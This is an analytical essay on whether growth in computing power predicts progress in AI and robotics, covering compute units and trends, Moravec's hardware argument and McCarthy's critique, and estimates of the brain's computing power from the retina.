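# Computing power as a predictor of progress in machine intelligence and robotics

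## What is measured and what is predicted

Since the 1970s, some researchers have tried to forecast the progress of machine intelligence and robotics from the growth of computing power, meaning the number of elementary operations a machine performs per second. They use computing power because the speed and price of computers are easy to look up, while intelligence has no agreed unit. The amount of computing a dollar buys has grown fairly smoothly for about a century. By extending this trend until it reaches an estimate of how much computing a brain does, researchers predict when machines will catch up. The best-known proponent is Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, who in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) expected computers suitable for humanlike robots to arrive in the 2020s.

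People who argue about such forecasts often mean different things by "computing power" and by "predict". This section covers units first, because much of the confusion starts with them.

### Instructions, operations and totals

The older literature measures computing power in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. An instruction is one basic step a processor can carry out, such as adding two numbers, fetching a value from memory, or jumping to another part of the program. Processors differ in how much a single instruction accomplishes, so a machine with very simple instructions can have a higher MIPS count than one that finishes the same job sooner. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Anders Sandberg objected that MIPS probably work well for comparing similar programs on similar machines but may mean little for very different systems, though he knew of no better measure.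 Moravec replied that he had used scores from standard test programs, which exercise memory as well as arithmetic, and converted them to MIPS at fixed rates. The tests usually agreed to within a factor of two. That is a fair answer for the desktop computers of the 1990s, but it does not help with brains, because nobody can run the tests on them.

Recent work counts floating-point operations (FLOP), which are arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part, and writes FLOP/s for the number performed per second. There is no fixed exchange rate with MIPS, since many instructions involve no arithmetic and some modern ones set off hundreds of multiplications at once. Grace (2015) used an empirical fit that Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had drawn through data on real computers:

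millions of FLOP/s = 2.3 × MIPS^0.89

For Moravec's brain estimate of 100 million MIPS, the formula gives about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, or roughly 0.3 floating-point operations per instruction. For a machine of 1 MIPS, it gives 2.3 per instruction. This nearly eightfold difference in the ratio is a serious problem unless one needs only the order of magnitude (the nearest factor of ten).

Chips built for AI add a further difficulty, because the number of operations they perform per second depends on the length of the numbers they work with. They run faster on short numbers, of 16, 8 or even 4 bits instead of 32. Short numbers have less precision and range, but IBM Research's *How low-precision computing boosts efficiency* explains that a language model's final output often comes out the same. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources going into AI, lists one version of Nvidia's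 H100 chip at 6.7 × 10^13 operations per second on 32-bit numbers and 2 × 10^15 on 8-bit integers, a factor of thirty. Its commentary on the same data puts the factor at 59, probably because that figure includes a mode in which the chip skips zeros. The 8-bit figures also count integer operations, which strictly speaking are not floating-point operations.

Ratings for robot computers show the same spread. *Introducing NVIDIA Jetson Thor, the Ultimate Platform for Physical AI* (Maheshwari, 2025) rates a single module at 2,070 trillion operations per second with 4-bit numbers and zero-skipping, 1,035 trillion with 4-bit numbers alone, and 517 trillion with 8-bit numbers. Comparing the largest of these figures with a brain estimate in ordinary FLOP/s considerably overstates the machine's relative computing power.

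People also confuse rates with totals, partly because they abbreviate both to "flops". FLOP/s is a speed, while training compute, the work that goes into producing a model, is a total measured in FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's language model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. One H100 running at its full 16-bit speed, about 10^15 operations per second, would need about 16,000 years to do that much work. Comparing an estimate of the brain's speed with such a total requires specifying a length of time.

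### Three kinds of compute growth

Price-performance is the number of operations per second that a dollar of hardware buys. Epoch AI divided the combined performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by the money spent on them, and found growth of about 49% a year after inflation (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%), a doubling every 1.7 years. Growth was 6% a year until mid-2024, then about 100% a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. To keep number formats from distorting the result, Epoch AI weighted each operation by its number of bits, so an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one. The performance figures are peak speeds from specification sheets, and real programs can run much slower.

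Part of the gain comes from smaller transistors. Intel's *Press Kit* defines Moore's law as the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years with minimal rise in cost. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, proposed a doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised it to every two years. The law concerns the number of components on a chip and does not directly predict the speed of programs or the size of budgets.

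Much of the remaining improvement comes from specialisation. Epoch AI estimates that short number formats and the circuits designed for them account for about half of the improvement in AI chip performance since their introduction. This matters for extrapolation because a designer who has gone from 32 bits to 4 can shorten the format only a few more times.

Training compute has grown far faster than price-performance. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the compute used to train the largest language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Better chips explain only a modest share of that growth. In an earlier breakdown, Epoch AI found that the number of chips per training run had grown by a factor of 1.7 a year, the length of runs by 1.5 and the speed of each chip by 1.4. The cost of training has grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year. Dividing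 the growth in compute by the growth in cost leaves about 1.4, close to the separate estimate for price-performance, so most of the growth in compute comes from higher spending.

Developers cannot keep increasing spending and training time indefinitely. Epoch AI calculates that a training run longer than about nine months is not worthwhile, since a developer who started later would have better chips and methods. It expects the largest runs to reach that length around 2027. Developers can still add chips, but Epoch AI notes that once the leading companies hold a much larger share of the world's AI chips, their growth will depend more directly on total production. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, half the rate of the largest training runs.

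Onboard compute is the computing power that a robot or vehicle carries. There seems to be no published yearly growth rate for it, so the best available evidence comes from comparing successive products. Maheshwari credits Jetson Thor, released in August 2025, with up to 7.5 times the computing power of its predecessor, Jetson Orin, which went on sale in 2022. That would be growth of about 80% a year. The gain on actual models was smaller, at 1.3 to 4.9 times for language and vision models and 2.7 times for the newer of two robot-control models. A 2.7-times gain is closer to 35% a year. Energy efficiency improved only 3.5 times, so about a factor of two in the 7.5-times increase came from drawing more power.

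A robot's battery limits how much electricity it can use to compute faster. *Where Does a Robot Think* (Chiam, Fong and Shan, 2026) notes that a humanoid stores about 2 kilowatt-hours and draws a few hundred watts in normal motion, while a single Blackwell data-centre chip draws 1.2 to 1.4 kilowatts. Cost is another limit, because the manufacturer must buy a computer for every robot. Some developers avoid both limits by running the model on a remote machine and sending commands over a network, but a late message can leave the robot acting on a scene that has already changed.

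Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, anticipated the split between training and use. He imagined that big computers at the factory would do the learning, and that they would be perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the processors in the robots. He was right that the training computers would be more powerful, but he greatly underestimated the gap. By Chiam and colleagues' comparison, the robot computer Thor has about a tenth of the computing power of one B200, a Blackwell chip. Epoch AI puts the largest known AI data centre at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which is equal to several million Thors. A forecast that holds for language models trained in such a data centre may not hold for a robot that relies on its onboard computer.

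### Three claims about hardware and intelligence

The forecasts also rest on claims of very different strength:

(a) Enough hardware is necessary. No program will match people on a machine that is too slow to run it.

(b) Progress keeps pace with hardware. As machines get faster, AI gets better at a corresponding rate.

(c) The date when hardware equals a brain tells us roughly when machines will reach human level.

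Few people deny (a), although algorithmic progress, the discovery of methods that need less computation for the same result, keeps changing how much computing power is enough. Włodzisław Duch, a sceptic in the *Peer Commentary*, agreed that speed was necessary and said that the machine also needed the proper structure. But (a) can be true while (b) is false, because a faster computer is not enough if nobody knows what program to write. Duch's example was Japan's Fifth Generation project, which advertised how many logical inferences per second its computers would perform but, in his judgement, achieved little.

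Hanson argued that researchers in many branches of AI believed they were held back by how little knowledge their programs contained, and that there was no particular reason to expect ability in those branches to track processor speed. He also asked whose hardware (b) refers to. If the typical researcher's computer determines the rate of progress, he reasoned, funders should dismiss most researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest.

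Moravec answered with a small model in which 1,000 researchers each have a 100-MIPS workstation, the cost of computing halves every year, and human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS. The workstations reach that level in year 20. If all but ten researchers are dismissed and the savings go to machines a hundred times as powerful, the hardware is ready in year 14. Moravec did not think this plan would work, because ten people could not get through the necessary trial and error in the time. He still held that computing power was the "pacing factor" under the conditions of the day, but he had conceded that (b) holds only while enough people are searching for the programs.

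Claim (b) concerns a slope, how much performance improves with each doubling of computing power. Claim (c) also requires a level, the point on the curve at which performance matches a human's, and it places that point at the computing power of a brain. Even exact knowledge of the slope would not establish that level.

Chess programs improved as they searched more positions, which is consistent with (b). But *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) reports that they reached world-champion strength with about one thirtieth of the computing power Moravec estimated for the human brain. He took this as support for his estimate, since Garry Kasparov might plausibly apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. He may be right, but nobody had measured that efficiency before the match, and an efficiency chosen afterward could have reconciled almost any result with almost any estimate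 of the brain's power. If each task has its own unknown fraction, we can't use the brain's total power to predict when machines will match people at any of them.

Grace argued for a more cautious version of (c), in which human-level AI is disproportionately likely to arrive during the period when hardware reaches brain level, but could arrive at another time. If that period passes without human-level AI, that would show that hardware was not overwhelmingly important. This version is much easier to defend than (c), but less useful for predicting a date.

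### What a tenfold error does to the date

Suppose (c) is true and the forecaster has simply misjudged the hardware required. If the true requirement is *k* times the estimate, and the relevant computing power multiplies by *g* each year, the forecast date moves by

delay in years = log *k* / log *g*

Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* reports that the capacity of computers doubled every 18 months from 1975 to 2009. A tenfold increase takes 3.3 doublings, so at that pace a tenfold error in the estimate of computing power needed shifts the predicted date by about five years. If computing power grows fivefold a year, as training compute has since 2020, the same error shifts the date by about 1.4 years.

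| Growth of computing power | Delay from a tenfold error | Delay from a thousandfold error |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 18 months | 5.0 years | 15 years |
| 49% a year (price-performance of AI chips) | 5.8 years | 17 years |
| 2.5 times a year (all AI chips sold) | 2.5 years | 7.5 years |
| 5 times a year (largest training runs) | 1.4 years | 4.3 years |

Errors of this size are plausible. Grace priced published estimates of the brain's computing power at 2015 hardware costs and got anything from $3 to $1 trillion an hour. With costs falling tenfold every four years, that range spread the possible dates across half a century. The date also depends on the assumed budget. Moravec based his prediction on when a brain's worth of computing would cost $1,000, while Grace thought someone would pay $1 million, and that difference alone moved the date by more than a decade.

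In the fivefold row, a tenfold shortfall in computing power delays a forecast by only 1.4 years, but that row applies only to the largest training runs, and only while their budgets keep growing. A forecast about a $1,000 robot brain belongs in the price-performance row. Even for training runs, the delay could reach 2.7 years. If spending and the length of runs stopped growing after the first year, developers would have covered a factor of five and would still need a factor of two, which would take another 1.7 years at 49% a year.

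## Moravec's argument that weak computers held AI back

Claim (b), that AI improves at the pace of its hardware, began with Moravec's complaint about slow progress in the mid-1970s, when he was a graduate student at Stanford trying to make a camera-guided cart find its way around obstacles. Computers had improved about tenfold every five years since AI research began, yet he found the results "embarrassingly sparse". Many leading researchers thought that the field lacked a theory, and that efficient intelligent machines would be easy to build once someone found the laws of intelligence. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) argued instead that weak computers were holding the field back.

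### The 1976 argument

The essay rests on four premises:

1. Intelligence evolved more than once, so it need not be very hard to build.
2. The computers that AI researchers use are about a million times less powerful than a human brain.
3. Because of this gap, researchers spend their effort looking for methods economical enough for weak machines, with no evidence that such methods exist.
4. With more power, they could run several wasteful methods, compare the results and improve the best ones.

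Moravec concluded that the field should get far more computing power and experiment with it. He expected prices to fall enough that, in about ten years, a million dollars would buy computing power equal to a brain's.

To support premise 1, Moravec cited the octopus. He said its last common ancestor with people resembled a hydra and had only a primitive net of nerves, so the two lines developed large brains and image-forming eyes separately. He described a film in which an octopus finds a lobster in a corked fishbowl and goes back and forth between the bowl and its den before pulling out the cork. His other main example was birds, which do well on learning tests that in mammals depend on the cortex, but use parts of the forebrain that mammals lack.

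These cases are good evidence that more than one design works, but weaker evidence that a working design is easy to find, since evolution took about two billion years by Moravec's count. He answered that people search much faster than evolution and can build in stages. If a device has 20 parts and each comes in two versions, testing every combination takes about a million trials. A designer who perfects four groups of five parts separately needs only 4 × 32 = 128 trials, plus a few more to fit the groups together. The result will probably be less efficient than the best possible design, which is one reason Moravec wanted computing power to spare.

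Moravec derived the factor of a million in premise 2 in two ways, one based on vision and the other on the switching rate of neurons. Both compared the brain with the PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories at the time.

Moravec supports premises 3 and 4 with a comparison to flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible long before people managed it. Moravec thought that flying with too little power for the weight was "heartbreakingly difficult", whereas with enough power even a shingle would fly. Engineers could refine their wings after some experience with bad aeroplanes. In his view, AI researchers were trying to design the perfect aeroplane from first principles because they had no engine.

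The comparison assumes that crude designs already exist and lack only power. That is true of the shingle, because a fast enough flow of air will lift almost any tilted surface. But most programs that give a wrong answer would give the same wrong answer on a computer a million times as fast, only sooner. Extra power helps only programs that do better when they do more work, such as those that search through possibilities or learn from examples. Moravec answered this objection by stating that "there are known brute force solutions to most AI problems", meaning methods that work by doing huge amounts of computation, but he did not say there what the solutions were.

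### Thirty years at one MIPS

By 1998 Moravec had added a historical argument. He wrote that general computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to a single AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS because AI laboratories bought cheaper computers as prices fell.

| Period | Typical AI computer | Price | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | IBM 704 | comparable to a 1998 supercomputer | a good fraction of 1 MIPS |
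| 1960s | PDP-1, PDP-6 | a few million dollars | a good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

Moravec blamed mainly a lack of money for the slow growth before 1990 in the computing power available to each AI program. Military support for research fell after the Vietnam War, and when funding recovered a little in the 1980s, more research groups had to share it. He also blamed habit and a lingering belief that the early machines should have been powerful enough. After 1990, researchers had no cheaper class of machine to switch to, and the power available to each program rose to 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 MIPS by 1998. In the same years, programs began to read text, transcribe speech and steer vehicles across the country. The paper's central claim, based on this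 history, is that AI performance tends to improve at the same pace as researchers' access to faster hardware.

Moravec's best evidence is chess, where programs kept improving while the rest of AI stood still. Computer makers lent chess programmers their largest machines for the publicity. Moravec (1977), in *INTELLIGENT MACHINES*, a revised version of the 1976 essay, had already noted that a program from Northwestern University won the Minnesota Open that year on a computer about 20 times as fast as those that earlier chess programs had used. But chess also had a method that benefits from speed, since a program that examines more moves usually plays better, and nobody knows how much a computer 100 times as fast would have helped a translation program of 1970.

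The 1990s are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Sphinx II, a speech recogniser from Carnegie Mellon, ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with 100 MIPS of extra signal-processing circuitry. It also learned from hundreds of hours of speech by thousands of volunteers and used statistical methods that earlier programs lacked. Better hardware, more data and better methods arrived together, so their timing can't show which mattered most.

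Character recognition fits premise 4 better. When ordinary computers reached 10 MIPS, the good programs relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Above 100 MIPS, programs appeared that could learn unusual typefaces from examples. The extra power let researchers use a different kind of method, as Moravec had predicted in 1976. But "at the same pace" is a stronger claim, because testing it requires a measure of performance to compare with computing power. Moravec had such a measure for chess, in players' ratings, and for little else.

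### Why reasoning came before seeing

Some programs did very well on one MIPS. Macsyma, a program from MIT, was better in many ways at symbolic algebra and calculus than most people experienced in those fields. Vision programs of the same years did simple tasks, such as deciding whether a screw was at the end of a shaft. Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* made this contrast famous. According to *AI Is Running Circles Around Robotics*, he observed that computers did well at mathematics, chess and IQ tests but could not match "the skills of a one-year-old when it comes to perception and mobility". People now call this Moravec's paradox.

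Moravec argued that computers beat people at arithmetic before they could match them at seeing and moving because of how the human brain evolved. Seeing and moving mattered to survival for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain specialise in them. Arithmetic is so recent that people do it badly, using parts of the brain that evolved for other purposes. He estimated that a person does general calculation at under a millionth of a MIPS, while the whole brain runs at 100 million MIPS. On these figures, a 1-MIPS computer calculates more than a million times as fast as a person but has only a hundred-millionth of the brain's total power.

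Moravec's 1998 paper compares human abilities to a landscape and computing power to water rising over it. Arithmetic and rote memory are lowlands that are already flooded, while chess and theorem proving are foothills. Locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are the peaks, which the water reaches last.

Moravec's argument combines two explanations of why perception is hard. If it is hard because the brain uses so many neurons for it, then faster computers should solve the problem. If it is hard because evolution took so long to perfect the design, then someone must still find a comparable design, and a faster computer helps only with the search. The paradox fits either explanation, so it can't show that Moravec was right to believe that extra power could make up for a clumsy design.

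Machines have acquired human abilities only partly in the order Moravec predicted. Speakers at a Fortune conference in December 2025 warned that humanoid robots could do backflips but still struggled to climb stairs or pick up a glass of water (Fortune, 2025). That fits Moravec's placing of hand-eye coordination among the hardest abilities to automate, though his contrast between reasoning and movement does not explain why backflips should be easier than climbing stairs, since both are movements. Conversation fits his order less well, because he expected machines to talk intelligently on any subject only once they had mastered the hardest abilities. Language models now write and program well, while robots remain clumsy, and *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (Gwern, 2026) proposes asking him how this affects his thesis. Part of the answer is probably that the internet supplied an enormous amount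 of text to learn from, but no comparable data on using hands.

### McCarthy's test

John McCarthy, who directed the Stanford AI laboratory and had given the field its name, wrote a page of notes on the 1976 essay within weeks. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he shared the general optimism but doubted the conclusions. He saw no guarantee that the ideas of the day would produce human-level intelligence, or human-level vision, even with a billion times the computing power, a thousand times more than Moravec had asked for. He also thought that existing computers, if programmed well enough, could reach human-level intelligence and perhaps human-level vision. But he allowed that the shortest path to AI might well include the millionfold increase Moravec wanted.

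He called the statement about known brute-force solutions "simply false", and he used Moravec's own figures to propose a test. On a PDP-10, one simple operation, such as sharpening the detail across a picture of a million points, took 160 seconds. Moravec had treated human vision as about a thousand such operations in succession. A PDP-10 could therefore do everything the visual system does to one picture in

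1,000 × 160 seconds = 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours.

Moravec's shortfall of 1.6 million comes from comparing the computer with the eye, which handles about ten pictures a second. The shortfall is only in speed, so anyone who knew the right thousand operations could run them on one picture over a weekend, in about 160,000 seconds, and show that the computer had understood it. McCarthy remarked that Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. On the laboratory's newer KL-10, which McCarthy took to be five times as fast, the run would take 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours.

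The test is a good one, and it seriously weakens Moravec's argument. He offered no such demonstration in 1977, although he repeated the sentence about known solutions word for word. Computer time can't have prevented a single run. Memory was tight, since a picture of a million points at 8 bits each would nearly fill the PDP-10's 9.4 million bits, but the machine could read the picture from disk in little more than a second. He lacked the list of operations. The brute-force solution was not known, at least for vision, and the comparison with the shingle fails on that point.

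### One run or a thousand

Premise 4 survives because it concerns finding a method, not running an existing one. Moravec's 1977 essay contains a reply, though he did not present it as one. His cart program needed several minutes of computing for each picture. He often could not tell whether a change had improved the program until it had processed tens of pictures, which took hours. He left many promising ideas untried because they would have slowed the program by another factor of 10 or 100, so that each trial would have taken days or weeks. This is one researcher's testimony about his own project, and he had an obvious interest in a faster computer, but the arithmetic supports his account.

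Suppose each trial of a full-scale vision program needs 20 pictures and one researcher has the computer all year. Moravec thought a program could cut its computation by a factor of ten by not applying every operation to every part of a picture, and McCarthy wanted to allow for a larger saving.

| Computer | One picture | One trial | Trials a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDP-10 | 44 hours | 37 days | 10 |
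| KL-10 | 9 hours | 7 days | 49 |
| KL-10 with the tenfold saving | 53 minutes | 18 hours | 490 |

If finding the right program takes a thousand trials, the search lasts a century on the PDP-10, twenty years on the KL-10, and two years on the KL-10 with the tenfold saving. But many people shared these machines, and Moravec estimated that each user got about a tenth of the power, which turns the two years back into twenty. A researcher could recover most of that loss by working with pictures of 256 by 256 points, which contain about a sixteenth as many points. The reply is right that slow machines delay discovery, but the delay could be minor or last a whole career, depending on details that nobody had settled in 1976.

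Slow runs sometimes succeeded. Several vision programs that picked parts out of a cluttered bin needed about an hour at 10 MIPS, and Moravec used them in 1998 to estimate that 10,000 MIPS would do the job at a useful speed. In effect he had adopted McCarthy's method. In 1996 EQP, a theorem-proving program, ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and proved a conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. The same proof would have taken nearly five years on a 1-MIPS machine. Moravec wrote that vision programs offered no evidence beyond about 10,000 MIPS because "research careers are too short, and computer memories too small".

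Learning changes the calculation much more. McCarthy's test assumes that people write the program and the computer only runs it. If the program has to learn from a million pictures, a PDP-10 would need about 5,000 years to process them all once at full scale, and even the KL-10 with the tenfold saving would need a century. These machines are therefore too slow for even one training run, though McCarthy's method can still test a finished program.

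Neither man seems to have expected this. Huxiu's *汉斯·莫拉维克：AI预言成真，但人类可能无法控制神经网络* (2026), a Chinese article about a recent interview with Moravec, reports that he considers AI broadly on track but admits one important misjudgement, which was to expect advanced AI to consist of modules that people programmed for particular functions, not neural networks that learn from data. So McCarthy had good reason to doubt that the field already had the ideas it needed. His confidence in the computers of 1976 looks much less justified. No one has written a program with human-level intelligence for a PDP-10, and the systems that now come closest rely on training that a PDP-10 could not have completed. On the evidence so far, McCarthy was roughly "right about theory but wrong about scale", a phrase from a list of questions on Gwern's page drafted by a language model, GPT-5.5 Pro.

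### Albanie's restatement

Samuel Albanie, a former computer-vision researcher who now works on evaluating AI systems, is a recent advocate of Moravec's argument. In *Reflections on 2025*, Albanie (2025) calls it the "Compute Theory of Everything" and connects it with Richard Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", which argues that methods able to exploit more computation win in the long run. Albanie came to believe the theory through his own work at Oxford, where he had spent months designing vision systems with carefully chosen assumptions built into their structure. In early 2021, a simpler system trained with far more computation beat his approach.

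Albanie's experience is what Moravec's 1976 argument predicts, since a clever, efficient method lost to a wasteful one once someone had enough computing power to run it. But it is a single case, from a field where a method that improved with scale already existed. McCarthy's doubt was about fields where no such method was known, and this case provides no evidence about them.

Albanie also states the theory more strongly than Moravec did. Moravec called processing power "an essential ingredient" that other researchers had left out, but Albanie presents Moravec's thesis as saying that intelligence is a story about processing power. Albanie lists octopuses, birds, whales and primates as four lineages in which intelligence evolved somewhat independently. However, Moravec had traced whales and people to a common mammal ancestor only 30 million years back, so those two lineages are much weaker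 evidence for premise 1 than the octopus is. Albanie also uses Moravec's 1998 sentence about performance and hardware as grounds for expecting no plateau, given how much new hardware companies plan to install in the next few years.

*The compute theory of everything* (2026), a post on the blog New Savanna, agreed that enough computing power is necessary but denied that it is sufficient, because language models are "a limited architecture". McCarthy made a similar objection fifty years earlier. Both objections are weak as forecasts because neither McCarthy nor the blogger said which missing idea would stop progress, or at what level of computing power. Albanie's forecast can at least be tested, since it will be wrong if the new hardware arrives and performance levels off.

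## Estimating the brain's computing power from the retina

To predict when hardware would match the brain, Moravec needed to estimate the brain's computing power in the same units as a computer's. For this comparison he chose the retina, the sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because physiologists understood it fairly well and robot builders had already written programs to do some of the same work.

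### The 1998 derivation

The retina has about 100 million neurons. Light-sensitive cells feed intermediate cells, which feed about a million ganglion cells, and the long fibres of the ganglion cells form the optic nerve. Each fibre carries a signal about one small patch of the image. Moravec took that signal to mark a difference in light between neighbouring points (an edge) or between one moment and the next (motion). His calculation has four steps:

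1. A million fibres carry a million edge or motion detections for each image.
2. The retina processes about ten images a second, which makes 10 million detections a second.
3. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 100 million MIPS.

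In one line, the estimate is 10^6 × 10 × 100 × 10^5 = 10^14 instructions a second.

This estimate is of the computing power needed to do the neurons' job, not to simulate them. It works out to 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. Moravec conceded that this was probably too little to simulate a real neuron, which can send 1,000 precisely timed pulses a second. His estimate assumed efficient programs that imitate groups of about a thousand neurons. In his 2000 essay *Ripples and Puddles*, he added that the requirement would rise, maybe by a lot, if the program had to represent every neuron, and would fall if programmers found shortcuts for larger pieces of the brain.

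Moravec's figures are not quite consistent. A thousand MIPS spread over the retina's 100 million neurons is 10 instructions per neuron per second, but he assigns the average brain neuron 1,000. The difference comes from step 4, because his figures give the brain 100,000 times the retina's volume but only 1,000 times as many neurons.

### The 1976 derivation

In 1976 Moravec had scaled his estimate up to the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes signals from the eyes. He treated the cortex as a thousand layers, each passing a more abstract picture to the next, which gave the thousand operations that McCarthy used in his test. At ten pictures a second and 160 seconds of PDP-10 time per operation, the PDP-10 was too slow by a factor of 1,000 × 10 × 160 = 1.6 million. Skipping parts of a picture reduced this tenfold to 160,000, which Moravec rounded down to 100,000.

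The PDP-10 executed about a million instructions a second, so processing a million points in 160 seconds took 160 instructions per point. One layer therefore required 1,600 MIPS, close to the 1,000 MIPS he estimated for the retina in 1998. His estimate of the computation needed for the basic step had hardly changed in 22 years.

In 1976 he multiplied by 1,000 to cover vision alone and then applied the tenfold reduction, whereas in 1998 he multiplied by 100,000 to cover the whole brain and applied no reduction. His estimate of the computing power needed for human-level performance rose from about a million MIPS to 100 million. In 1976 he had also supported the lower figure with a count of neurons.

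Volume was probably the better choice. Moravec got his thousand layers by comparing the thickness of the visual cortex with the depth of the neurons that perform one operation. But the human cortex is only 2 to 4 millimetres thick. A thousandth of that is thinner than the body of a neuron, so the cortex can't contain a thousand such layers.

The revision also partly explains why Moravec's forecast changed from a million-dollar machine in the mid-1980s to a $1,000 machine in the 2020s. If computing power doubles every 18 months, a hundredfold higher requirement adds ten years and a thousandfold smaller budget adds fifteen. He had also expected costs to fall a thousandfold between 1976 and 1986, but doubling every 18 months would reduce them only a hundredfold.

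### What the retina does and what it costs

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, returned to Moravec's approach in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He calls it the functional method. The method is to find a part of the brain whose job a program can already do, count the program's operations, and scale up to the whole brain.

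Carlsmith points out that the retina does more than detect edges and motion. It adapts to bright and dim light and suppresses vision while the eye jumps from one point to another. It also anticipates where a moving object will be, which compensates for the delay in its own signals, and responds when a flash is missing from a regular series. These tasks increase the computation needed to produce each optic nerve fibre's signal without increasing the number of fibres.

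Ten images a second is also a simplification. People cannot tell separate images apart above that rate, but they can see a light flicker at up to about 50 flashes a second. In 1976 Moravec attributed this sensitivity to flicker to special operators. If the whole retina had to run at 50 images a second, the estimate would be five times as high.

The figure of 100 instructions came from Moravec's experience with robot vision. Barak Pearlmutter, one of the experts Carlsmith consulted, expected it to be accurate for the operations Moravec had in mind. The figure assumes efficient code. In 1976 Moravec wrote that the same vision programs would need 10 to 100 times as much computing power in interpreted Lisp, which was easier to program in but slower to run.

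Newer models of the retina require far more computation. Carlsmith examined two neural networks that predict the pulses of individual ganglion cells, whereas Moravec considered only edge detection. Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained one in 2019 on the responses of salamander cells to natural scenes. Its predictions had a correlation above 0.7 with the recorded responses, compared with a reliability of 0.8 for the cells themselves. Batty and colleagues trained the other in 2017 on primate cells, and it captured about 80% of the variation that a model could explain.

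| Source of the price | Operations per fibre per second | Whole retina |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec's edge and motion detectors | 1,000 | 10^9 |
| Maheswaranathan and colleagues' network | about 10^7 | 10^13 |
| Batty and colleagues' network | about 10^8 | 10^14 |

These estimates depend heavily on how many cells share a network. The salamander network uses about 20 billion FLOP/s to predict a single cell, but most of that computation is in a first layer that other cells can share. Carlsmith divided the total among 2,500 cells, which gives about 10 million FLOP/s each. If he had divided it among the 5 to 15 cells in a typical experiment, the result would have been about 200 times as high. He assumed no sharing for the primate network because he did not know how its computation would grow with the number of cells.

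The networks probably use more computation than necessary, too. The salamander network uses 20 billion FLOP/s to process a black-and-white image of 50 by 50 points. EfficientNet-B2, a network that names the main object in a photograph, needs half as much to process ten colour images a second, each with 20 times as many points. It must detect edges, since it could hardly recognise objects without them. Carlsmith also found it surprising that the tasks Moravec left out would multiply the computation required by 10,000 or more. For a forecast about robots, which need to see but not to reproduce a salamander's nerve pulses, Moravec's estimate is likely closer, though still too low for everything a retina does.

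### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec's multiplier assumes that a cubic millimetre of brain computes about as much as a cubic millimetre of retina. Carlsmith notes that the retina probably changes less with experience, that its cells have fewer connections, and that signals mostly flow through it in one direction, while in the cortex they loop back. He also notes that the retina must be transparent and fit inside an eye. Of these differences, the brain's greater capacity to learn seems most likely to increase the computation needed to match brain tissue, because Moravec's 100 instructions cover a fixed operation without any learning.

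Moravec thought that scaling up from the retina might instead overestimate the brain's computing power, because vision matters so much to survival that evolution may have packed more computation into the retina than into average tissue. Markus Meister, a neuroscientist who studies the retina, told Carlsmith that it was not especially simple compared with other neural circuits. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

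Anders Sandberg objected to using volume because the retina and the brain differ in structure, and preferred to count neurons. Moravec replied that retinal neurons are unusually small and that evolution can replace one large neuron with two small ones that together use about the same energy and materials. His reply is a reasonable objection to counting neurons, but it supports volume only as a rough measure of the energy and materials that neural tissue requires.

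The volume Moravec used for the retina is also much too small. He described the retina as less than a centimetre square, or under 100 square millimetres. A human eyeball is about 24 millimetres across and the retina lines more than half of the inside, so its area is roughly 1,000 square millimetres. Carlsmith cites Rahul Sarpeshkar's figure of 2,500 square millimetres, which can't be right because the whole surface of the eyeball is only about 1,800 square millimetres. With an area of 1,000 square millimetres and a thickness between Sarpeshkar's 0.16 and Moravec's 0.5 millimetres, the brain has about 3,000 to 9,000 times the volume of the retina, rather than 100,000 times.

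Energy use gives a similar answer. Carlsmith's multiplier for energy is 4,000, but it is based on Sarpeshkar's figure for area, and using the smaller area would raise it to about 10,000. Counting connections between neurons gives a much larger multiplier, 100,000 to a million, though Carlsmith did not know the source of the retina's connection count.

The table below changes one input at a time, counting a floating-point operation as one instruction. The last column is based on computing power doubling every 18 months.

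| Change to Moravec's 1998 calculation | Factor | Whole brain, operations per second | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10^14 | none |
| 160 instructions per detection | × 1.6 | 1.6 × 10^14 | 1 year later |
| 50 images a second | × 5 | 5 × 10^14 | 3.5 years later |
| Multiplier of 10,000 (energy, or volume with a realistic retina) | ÷ 10 | 10^13 | 5 years earlier |
| Multiplier of 1,000 (neurons) | ÷ 100 | 10^12 | 10 years earlier |
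| Multiplier of a million (connections, high end) | × 10 | 10^15 | 5 years later |
| Price from the salamander network | × 10,000 | 10^18 | 20 years later |
| Price from the primate network | × 100,000 | 10^19 | 25 years later |

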